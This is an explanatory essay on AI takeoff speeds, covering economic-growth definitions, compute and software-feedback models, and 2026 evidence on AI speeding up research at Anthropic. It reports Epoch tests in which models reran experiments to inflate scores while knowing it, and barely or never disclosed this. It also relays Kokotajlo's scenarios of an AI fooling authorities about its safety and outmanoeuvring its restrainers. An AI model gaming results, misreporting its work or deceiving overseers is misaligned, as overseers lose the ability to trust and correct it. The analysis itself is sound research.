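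Byrnes's most important claim for takeoff is that once the new approach does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take very little extra work. One critic, who expected a slower takeoff, found his arguments for this unconvincing, but allowed that Byrnes might only be stating his view, or might be withholding details that would help somebody build such a system. Deep learning did not develop this way. AlexNet was impressive in 2012, but getting from there to systems that could do a wide range of office tasks took years of work and enormous investment. For Byrnes to be right, the next approach would have to be very different in this respect.

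If even a few years passed between a new approach's first sign of promise and a dangerous result, competitors would have time to copy the idea, as they did with the transformer. But developers would have much more computing power than the deep learning pioneers had, and AI systems that could help with the work. Those systems would shorten the delay, both for the discoverers and for any rivals who had learned of the idea.

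His scenario also depends on whether someone finds the new approach before language models transform the economy. Language models were still improving quickly at the end of 2026. If they transform the economy first, the new approach will arrive in the world Christiano predicted, and its inventors will have to outpace companies whose research AI has already accelerated. If language models stall instead, a small team with a better idea would face much weaker competition.

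## Economic growth as the test of a slow takeoff

Christiano predicted that AI would transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful, and he stated this in a form that people could one day confirm with statistics. His 2018 essay defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected output to double over eight years before it first doubled over two. World output is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world's economies produce. Christiano chose this measure because he thought rapid growth would be a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military ones.

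If output doubles every T years, then:

yearly growth = 2^(1/T) − 1

| Time for output to double | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 4.7% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A slow takeoff therefore includes four years in which growth averages at least 19% a year. The table below shows two invented world economies over ten years.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
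|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 4% | 6% | 9% | 13% | 18% | 25% | 35% | 50% | 72% | 105% |
| Fast takeoff | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 8% | 20% | 300% |

In the slow takeoff, output grows 2.25-fold during years 4 to 7, and the first twelve months in which it doubles don't begin until late in year 9. In the fast takeoff, output grows by 42% during years 6 to 9 and then quadruples in year 10. People would live through four years of growth at 25% or more before the economy first doubled in a calendar year in the slow takeoff, compared with one year at 20% in the fast takeoff.

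### Hanson's forecast under the 2018 definition

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that output might begin to double annually within three years of visibly leaving its usual path. He gave no year-by-year figures, so the path worked out here is an illustration and not his own calculation. Suppose the growth rate rises exponentially over those three years, from 4.6% (a doubling every 15 years) to 69% (a doubling every year):

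r(t) = 4.6% × 15^(t/3)

Here t is the number of years since growth left its usual path. The rates are continuously compounded, which is why 69% is enough for a full doubling in a year. Suppose also that growth was a steady 4.6% beforehand and keeps accelerating at the same pace after year 3. The doublings then fall as follows:

| First doubling over | Begins | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years | year −5.5 | year 2.5 |
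| Four years | year −1.1 | year 2.9 |
| Two years | year 1.1 | year 3.1 |
| One year | year 2.5 | year 3.5 |

The four-year doubling ends about five months after the one-year doubling begins and seven months before it ends. This counts as a slow takeoff if the four-year doubling only has to end before the one-year doubling ends, but not if it has to end before the one-year doubling begins.

If the four-year doubling only has to finish first, the path counts as a slow takeoff, but so does almost any other. When output doubles in one year, it also at least doubles over the four years ending on the same date, unless the economy shrank over the first three. The four-year doubling therefore finishes first, if only by a few hours. Even an economy that grew by 3% a year and then doubled overnight would qualify. The definition rules out such a jump only if the four-year interval has to end before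 the one-year interval starts, which is how AI Impacts reads it in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020).

On that reading, Hanson forecast a fast takeoff, though it missed being slow by only five months. It would have passed the test for a slow takeoff if the same rise in growth had taken a little over four years instead of three. It would also have passed, narrowly, if growth had levelled off at 69% after year 3, because the first one-year doubling would then have run from year 3 to year 4. But Hanson thought output might grow a million-fold in the two years after it began doubling annually. That requires even sharper acceleration than the formula gives, and brings the first one-year doubling forward by about another month.

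The time scale changed very little between 2008 and 2018, and it probably grew longer, though people tend to assume it shrank. Christiano's "slow" takeoff has to last slightly longer than the transition Hanson forecast in 2008, so Hanson's forecast falls just on the fast side of Christiano's definition.

### The test applied to past growth

Christiano's rule compares a doubling over any number of years with an earlier one over four times as many, so it also works for periods when growth was much slower. AI Impacts applied it to estimates of world output on Wikipedia, most of which came from the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and found two apparent cases of a fast takeoff:

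- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years. It had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years, apparently without any earlier doubling in as few as 24,000. At the rate of growth just before this period, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years.

The older case seems to coincide with the beginning of farming, but the records are sparse and AI Impacts was less sure of it. Output also doubled in the three centuries after 1300, following two centuries of decline. This was not technically a fast takeoff, because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200.

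The Industrial Revolution is not on the list. Hanson counted it as one of his abrupt switches between growth modes, but by Christiano's rule it was a slow takeoff that lasted centuries. If the next transition followed exactly the same curve, compressed into a few years, it would be slow too. Since Hanson based his three-year forecast on the Industrial Revolution, this is a reason to give little weight to the five months by which the illustrated path fails Christiano's test. Hanson also considered a more sudden transition like the switch to farming, and that one would probably fail by a clear margin.

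Anything faster than a slow takeoff would therefore be rare but not unprecedented. One or two prehistoric cases are too few to give a useful probability, especially when the figures are largely guesswork.

### Steady AI progress, sudden growth

A critic of the definition argued that AI could improve gradually and still fail the test. AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, so its effect on total output may be hard to see until it is nearly as large as everything else combined.

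Christiano replied with arithmetic. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles in one year when AI output goes from equaling human output to three times as much. Over the preceding four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to the level of human output, which nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest, so the takeoff only just counts as slow. The table compares this with AI output that quadruples every year, holding human output at 100.

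| Year | AI output if it triples | Total | AI output if it quadruples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 0.8 | 101 |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 3.1 | 103 |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 12.5 | 113 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 200 | 300 |

If AI output quadruples each year, total output grows by only half in the four years before it first doubles in a single year. Adding ordinary growth of 3% a year in the human part raises that to about two thirds, still well short of doubling. AI progress is steady whether its output triples or quadruples each year, and neither case contains anything like the leap that Yudkowsky expected. The definition therefore puts tripling and quadrupling on opposite sides of the line between slow and fast takeoff, which is not the disagreement most people had in mind.

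Christiano thought the economic output of general AI systems was growing more than threefold a year at the time. He raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, as he defined it, from 30% to between 40 and 50%. But he now placed nearly all of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, and less than 10% on more extreme ones. His critics could fairly say he had retreated from the forecast as worded, but he had become more confident in the underlying claim.

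Christiano expected the real economy to fit his forecast better than the table suggests. People and AI systems often make each other more productive, in which case AI raises output before it can replace anyone. His critic thought this effect would be negligible. Christiano also thought a slow takeoff was very likely if AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI could transform the world. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions by then, he thought that whether the takeoff counted as slow would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

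Bottlenecks can produce the same sudden effect. Economists measure real output by pricing a basket of goods. Suppose AI makes half of the basket, by cost, ten times cheaper and leaves the other half alone. The whole basket now costs 55% of what it did, so the same resources buy about 1.8 baskets. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, they buy about 2.0. The further thousandfold improvement raises measured output by only about 10%, because the other half now accounts for nearly all of the cost. If AI later learns to produce that half as well, output rises sharply, even though the technology had been improving for years.

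Statisticians would also have to put a value on AI research while it is still under way. Christiano thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast on some plausible measures of output and slow on others. He suggested that the most charitable measure would come from alien accountants who looked at Earth and priced everything at its long-run value. No statistical office does this, so a conclusion drawn correctly from published figures could still miss much of what he meant.

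### Regulation and slow adoption

Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay ordinary until the world ended. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling of world output would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the latter. In his exchange with Christiano, he said that world output tends to return to its trend because so many laws and institutions hold it there. Those laws and institutions would not constrain an AI that built its own advanced nanotechnology.

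He pointed out that governments could already raise output enormously by opening their borders and allowing more housing, but choose not to. If building houses is illegal for people, he wrote, it will be illegal for AIs too. Flawless machine translation might arrive years before AGI, but it would leave most barriers to hiring foreign workers in place, because they have nothing to do with language.

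Christiano found it plausible that some places would refuse to build things, but unlikely that the whole world would. A participant in another discussion added that rules which survive when growth is 2 or 3% might not survive when a rival country is growing at 20 or 30%. This is a reasonable argument about where the economy ends up, but a weaker defence of the four-year test, because governments need time to notice that they are falling behind, change their laws and let somebody build the factories. All of this, and a doubling of output, must happen before AI becomes powerful enough to double output in a year.

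Adoption is slow even where nobody forbids it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt describe research suggesting that a very widely useful technology, such as the steam engine or the electric dynamo, can at first reduce output and productivity because firms have to pay to reorganise around it. But Christiano expected AI to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so that companies could deploy a system and profit from it in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared.

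Some people concluded that the definition should change. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* proposes a separate term for a world that has very strong AI tools but where most people are no richer, because governments have kept the tools out of fields such as housing and medicine. A reader made a similar distinction in a comment on *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a post about the economist Eli Dourado's doubts that AI will raise output much. If Dourado is right, the reader wrote, one should expect a slow takeoff without economic consequences, not a sudden takeoff. That would preserve the claim that capability rises gradually, but it would remove Christiano's reason for expecting a warning, which was that weaker AI would have visibly transformed the world.

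Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn the disagreement into a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before AI caused a catastrophe, compared with the 3 or 4% that was then normal. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. He said such a year was compatible with his view, but if growth reached 10% because AI had become ubiquitous, he would agree that this looked like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Economic statistics might one day support Christiano, but Yudkowsky could not win the bet before the world ended, because a year of 10% growth could still come until then.

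### Losing control before growth rises

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that economic output is the wrong thing to watch even if nothing blocks adoption. He was concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. That point and faster economic growth would each follow, after some delay, from some set of AI abilities. He saw no reason why the two should happen together, and thought the point of no return might well come first.

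His reasons are mostly practical. Speeding up the world economy means automating a large share of all jobs, which requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single brilliant AI that costs a million dollars a day would be useless for that, but could be worth the money to a political faction. The economy also needs new products, factories and robots, which take years to build. Taking power can be faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not need to conquer anything. If the method its developers used to make it safe had failed, it might only have to persuade the authorities that the method had worked, and many respected people would already be saying so. Governments locked in a rivalry might also keep their best systems secret and off the market, which would keep growth low.

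He also cited the European conquests. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World growth did not pick up much until around 1850, so the people they had conquered would have learned very little by watching world output.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a critic questioned whether growth in 1700 was still ordinary. Kokotajlo replied that he had picked 1700 because growth first began to look unusual then, and by that time it was already too late. In modern terms, he said, it was as if American output doubled in 15 years and then again in seven, and observers suspected a new era only at the end of the seven. This makes the example less striking, since some acceleration had begun, but his point about warning mostly stands. He admitted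 that the comparison was far from perfect. One weakness is that the European empires took two centuries to reach that position, which is weak evidence about whether an AI could do it in the few years before growth takes off.

Kokotajlo described two scenarios in which Christiano's test gives a misleading answer:

- AI improves for years in full view, with many developers, profitable products and several alarming failures. Factories and regulators are slow, however, so growth goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. The test labels this a fast takeoff, although the world had plenty of warning.
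- A government requisitions the country's computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of its thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres everyone who might restrain it, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, and output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The test labels this a slow takeoff, although it was over before most people knew it had started.

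Kokotajlo proposed calling a takeoff slower to the extent that, just before the point of no return, smaller failures had already occurred, the AI systems in use were varied, people were widely alarmed, progress was spread over many projects, and the world had already become strange. These conditions are more relevant than economic growth to someone preparing for AI, but they are much harder to measure, and two observers could easily disagree about all five. Kokotajlo accepted this vagueness because he thought the more precise definition measured the wrong thing. He thought the market value of leading AI projects might be a better indicator than world output, since investors can react years before the factories exist.

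There are many more ways to be useful than to be dangerous, so one would expect some extra growth before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo replied that faster growth might require AI to automate something like 30% of human tasks, and it didn't seem crazy to him that one of the dangerous abilities would be among them. When they discussed the essay, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. Kokotajlo had called his own arguments inconclusive, and he listed possibilities without giving their probabilities. His arguments don't show that Christiano's forecast is wrong, but they do show that waiting for the growth figures before acting is a large risk, because the forecast could fail in a way that leaves no time to respond.

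### World growth in 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) projected that the world economy would grow by 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 figure was 0.3 percentage points higher than the OECD's September forecast, partly because of the boom in AI investment. At 3.2% a year, output takes 22 years to double.

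The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had been slightly gloomier in October, when it expected world growth of 3.1% for 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The AI boom was offsetting some of the damage from a sharp rise in oil and gas prices. Its benefits were concentrated, with the United States and China accounting for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment.

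Most of this effect comes from spending on AI, not from work that AI does. Building data centres adds to output just as building anything else does. Hou Xintong's *IMF: Global growth slows to 3.1%, inflation risk rekindled* (2026) reports the IMF's view that AI has so far boosted demand, and that its long-run effect on productivity remains to be seen. Christiano's argument depends on AI raising productivity. An investment boom could lift growth for a few years and then collapse, without AI having replaced or improved much human work.

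The OECD estimated that AI could add between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people used it more widely and intensively. Even with an extra 0.6 points of growth a year, world output would take more than 18 years to double. The OECD also found no evidence that AI had reduced overall employment. Fewer than 10% of individuals used it every day at work, and most firms that had adopted it had not yet reorganised around it. The productivity estimates start from these levels of adoption, so they are a poor guide to the effects of much more capable systems.

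Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth in 2026, but it isn't evidence against Christiano's view, because AI that is tripling its output can still barely affect total output three or four years before it dominates. The figures rule out a slow takeoff that is already well advanced, and they limit how soon one could be complete. If the OECD's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are right, output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2029 and 2030 to double over the four years from 2027 to 2030. Anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030 therefore has little reason to expect a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, however smoothly AI improves until then.

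## How long a continuous takeoff would last

Hanson took his estimate of a few years from economic history, and Christiano took his from rough guesses about how quickly AI was improving. Neither modelled AI research in much detail. Others have since tried to, and in 2026 an outside group measured how fast one leading company was improving its AI.

### Davidson's three years

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a model of how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" meant that companies would profit from switching to AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson started at 20% because he thought a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could account for 5%, and that by 50%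 AI might already have transformed the world. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the number of calculations that go into training an AI system with the quality of the training methods. If better methods let a developer train an equally good system with a tenth of the calculations, each calculation is worth ten of the old ones. For the largest training run in the world:

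effective compute = software quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as one able to do 20% of them. He thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

People can close this gap by spending more on training, chips and software research. AI can also help by doing part of the research on chips and software. Both then improve faster, so the next AI system is more capable and can do more of the research. AI also makes the economy grow faster, which gives companies more money to spend on training. Davidson calculated the length of takeoff with and without this feedback.

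| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, no help from AI | 8 years |
| More detailed model of human investment, no help from AI | about 12 years |
| The same model with help from AI | about 5 years |
| Median of many runs with different inputs | about 3 years |

The simple estimate assumes that effective compute roughly triples each year, so it takes eight years to grow 10,000-fold. The more detailed model includes bottlenecks left out of the simple one. The final median is under five years partly because Davidson allowed that AI research might be easier for AI than most other work. One run in ten finished in less than ten months, and another one in ten took more than twelve years.

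Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do all cognitive work. By then, AI would multiply the research effort on software more than tenfold, and software quality was already doubling about once a year without that help.

In the model, the gap is also smaller if human-level AI needs relatively little computing power, and companies can then cross much of it just by devoting more of the world's chips to a single training run. AI that arrives early therefore tends to take off quickly. This counts against the hope in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* that AI would arrive early and take off slowly.

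Davidson assumed that AI improves continuously with research effort, so his result is not evidence for continuity. His model left out training data and the delays in training and deploying new systems. It could estimate when AI would add a given amount to world output, but not when AI would become good at deceiving people. Kokotajlo made a similar complaint about using output to measure takeoff.

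The model's median date for human-level AI was 2043. By November 2026, forecasters using a newer model, also built around effective compute, expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. Recent work concentrates on what happens inside AI companies, because AI could transform AI research before it has much effect on the rest of the economy.

### When research speeds itself up

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considered what would happen if AI could do all AI research without people and nobody built more chips. Developers can get more out of the chips they already have by improving training methods, data, or the design of the neural network. These improvements don't require new chip factories, which skeptics of an intelligence explosion often point out take a long time to build.

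Research would at first become much faster because a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. After that, better software would let the same chips do more research, but further improvements would take more work because researchers find the easy ones first. Whether progress kept accelerating would depend on which effect was stronger.

A number called r describes the balance. It is the number of times software capability doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Doubling that effort makes software four times as good if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as good if r is 0.5.

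Suppose that whenever software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do research twice as fast. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before it, but the research goes twice as fast. The time that a doubling takes therefore changes each time by a factor of:

2^(1/r) / 2

The table shows how this works out if the first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good.

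| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 month | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 1 month | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 | 25 months |
| 0.5 | 1 month | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 85 years |

Each doubling is quicker than the last if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1, in which case the explosion fades. With an r of 0.5, the first five doublings take 31 months and the next five take more than 80 years.

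Progress can be extremely fast even when r is below 1, the value people often treat as the dividing line between an explosion and no explosion. With an r of 0.8 and a first doubling that takes a month, progress gradually slows, but software still becomes a thousand times as good in about two years. The starting speed can matter as much as r. If the first doubling took a year instead, the same improvement would take more than three years even with an r of 2.

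The table shows no jumps. Each doubling time is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number, so anyone who had timed two doublings could predict the third. When r is above 1, software follows the same kind of curve Christiano described in 2021. Nobody knows how many doublings a fixed number of chips would allow before progress stopped. A takeoff could therefore be continuous in the sense Christiano cared about and still be over in a few months.

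To estimate r, one can compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In an invented example, if software doubled in quality every 12 months while cumulative effort doubled every 18, each doubling of effort would have brought 1.5 doublings of quality, and r would be 1.5. Eth and Davidson used rates of improvement from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and took the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which would put r above 1.

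The number of researchers is an imperfect proxy, because the computing power available for experiments was also growing quickly. If the extra chips caused much of the progress, the historical record exaggerates what researchers could do with a fixed number of chips. Eth and Davidson treat this as one of two main obstacles to their scenario, along with training time. If every generation of AI needed a three-month training run, a company could produce only four generations a year, no matter how fast its AI researchers worked.

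They expected both obstacles to slow progress, but not necessarily to prevent an intelligence explosion, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient and could continue to do so. This is plausible, but a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner can't also use it to train a more capable system.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, think the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. For example, a company could cut a research team's computing budget and see how much less the team discovered.

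### Twice as fast at Anthropic

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR staff examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

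Most of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

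Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

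Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The redacted material may not be decisive, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The assessment was still a considerable improvement on relying on Anthropic's own account. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that most information about AI and its risks had come from AI companies themselves.

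In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

Progress can look less continuous when unreleased models are left out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, with the usual rate of progress before and after. With internal models included, this looks like a general acceleration. Anyone outside the company who was watching for a discontinuity would have been relying on incomplete data.

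### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought people were underestimating what a doubling implied. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that AI companies improve their models with more computing power as well as better software. If only software progress speeds up, its pace has to more than double for the overall pace of progress to double.

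Suppose each side used to contribute half. Software progress then has to triple:

½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2

If software used to contribute two thirds, its pace has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better software takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast. Because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, Cotra thought the necessary speedup might be about 10-fold after several months at this pace. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12-fold.

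Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because people on large teams get in each other's way.

The estimate depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If the researchers' speed counted for a third of software progress instead of half, they would have to work 8 to 27 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The match with what staff reported is encouraging, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

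Cotra's arithmetic is also a reason to expect bottlenecks. If making researchers ten times as fast only doubles overall progress, much larger speedups will produce less than one might imagine. In the same simple model, making them a hundred times as fast would multiply software progress by ten. With computing power growing as before and contributing half of the original pace, total progress would be about 5.5 times as fast:

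½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5

That is still more than five years of progress in a year. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### A late arrival of an older method

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in a November 2026 entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had started rising about twice as fast once before, in mid-to-late 2024, just after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems step by step before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, because they were not yet good enough.

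Almost all of the 2024 speedup came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their scores also began rising about twice as fast. If AI assistance had caused a new acceleration on top of the first, one might expect the best models in the industry to be improving at four times the original rate, but they weren't. So nostalgebraist asked whether Anthropic had simply got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

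This fits some of METR's own findings. METR thought that causes other than AI had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers. But METR's guess of 80% was about why progress was still fast in October 2026. Its reasons for that guess are redacted, and the public data don't settle the question.

The two explanations imply different trends for 2027. If the main cause is a new training method, which raises the rate of progress once, scores should then climb along a steeper but straight line. If the main cause is AI assistance, and better models give more assistance, the line should keep getting steeper.

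### What the agents could not do

Two weeks after METR, OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers how its staff use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved complex code for running finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of computing a day on the agents.

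*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could do a whole research project. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. It compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

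Sol's method got 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after Epoch corrected for how much the method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them.

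Epoch then tried newer models that had probably encountered the paper during training. They still failed to match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem. This was a single task, and Epoch emphasised how quickly models were improving. But the result matters for Eth and Davidson's scenario, which begins only when AI can do the entire job without people. In November, Epoch also gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

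Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks mislead about how close AI is to automating research, because they mostly contain narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

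METR and Epoch could both be right, since AI might make human researchers much faster without being able to replace them. But this speedup would be limited if the work other than coding were a strict bottleneck, a case Thomas Kwa of METR considered. In one reader's example, coding used to take half of a researcher's time. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the researcher could at most double the time spent on everything else, so useful output could at most double.

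By the same reasoning, a 10-fold speedup would require AI to eliminate nearly all the time researchers used to spend on at least 90% of their work. This is hard to reconcile with agents failing at more than half of the tasks that take a few hours. The bottleneck might be less strict than Kwa's case assumes, or Anthropic's internal models might be considerably better than the ones Epoch tested. The researchers might also not be ten times as fast, in which case something else explains part of the doubling.

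### Forecasts after METR's report

METR's findings immediately affected the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and had published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent, both during 2027.

For most of 2026, real-world progress seemed slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. At the slower pace, the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had changed their forecasts only slightly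 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Then came METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. The figure is roughly what one gets by attributing 80% of METR's acceleration to AI:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

On this measure, they thought the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined this milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

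They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's skill at choosing promising research | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speedup gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
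| Run their full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 |

The February date moves later if one also assumes that the speedup was only 1.2-fold in May.

The estimates agree quite well, but they aren't independent, since most rely on METR's report or on information from Anthropic. The observation was also very unlikely under the group's own model. Even the most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026, so either the model or the observation may be wrong. The full-model estimate assumes the observation is correct. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, much of the change in the forecast would have to be reversed.

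The group's record over the year is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of both faster and slower progress. In nine months, its members went from thinking the world was well behind their scenario to thinking it was ahead. They published the November update quickly because of its urgency and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusions.

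### Short timelines and long takeoffs

Early in 2026, Cotra noticed that people who disagreed about the danger from AI no longer disagreed much about when advanced AI would arrive. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) suggests that many people who aren't very worried expect AGI within a few years but think it will take much longer to transform the world.

She proposed measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. If AI became able in 2028 to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year.

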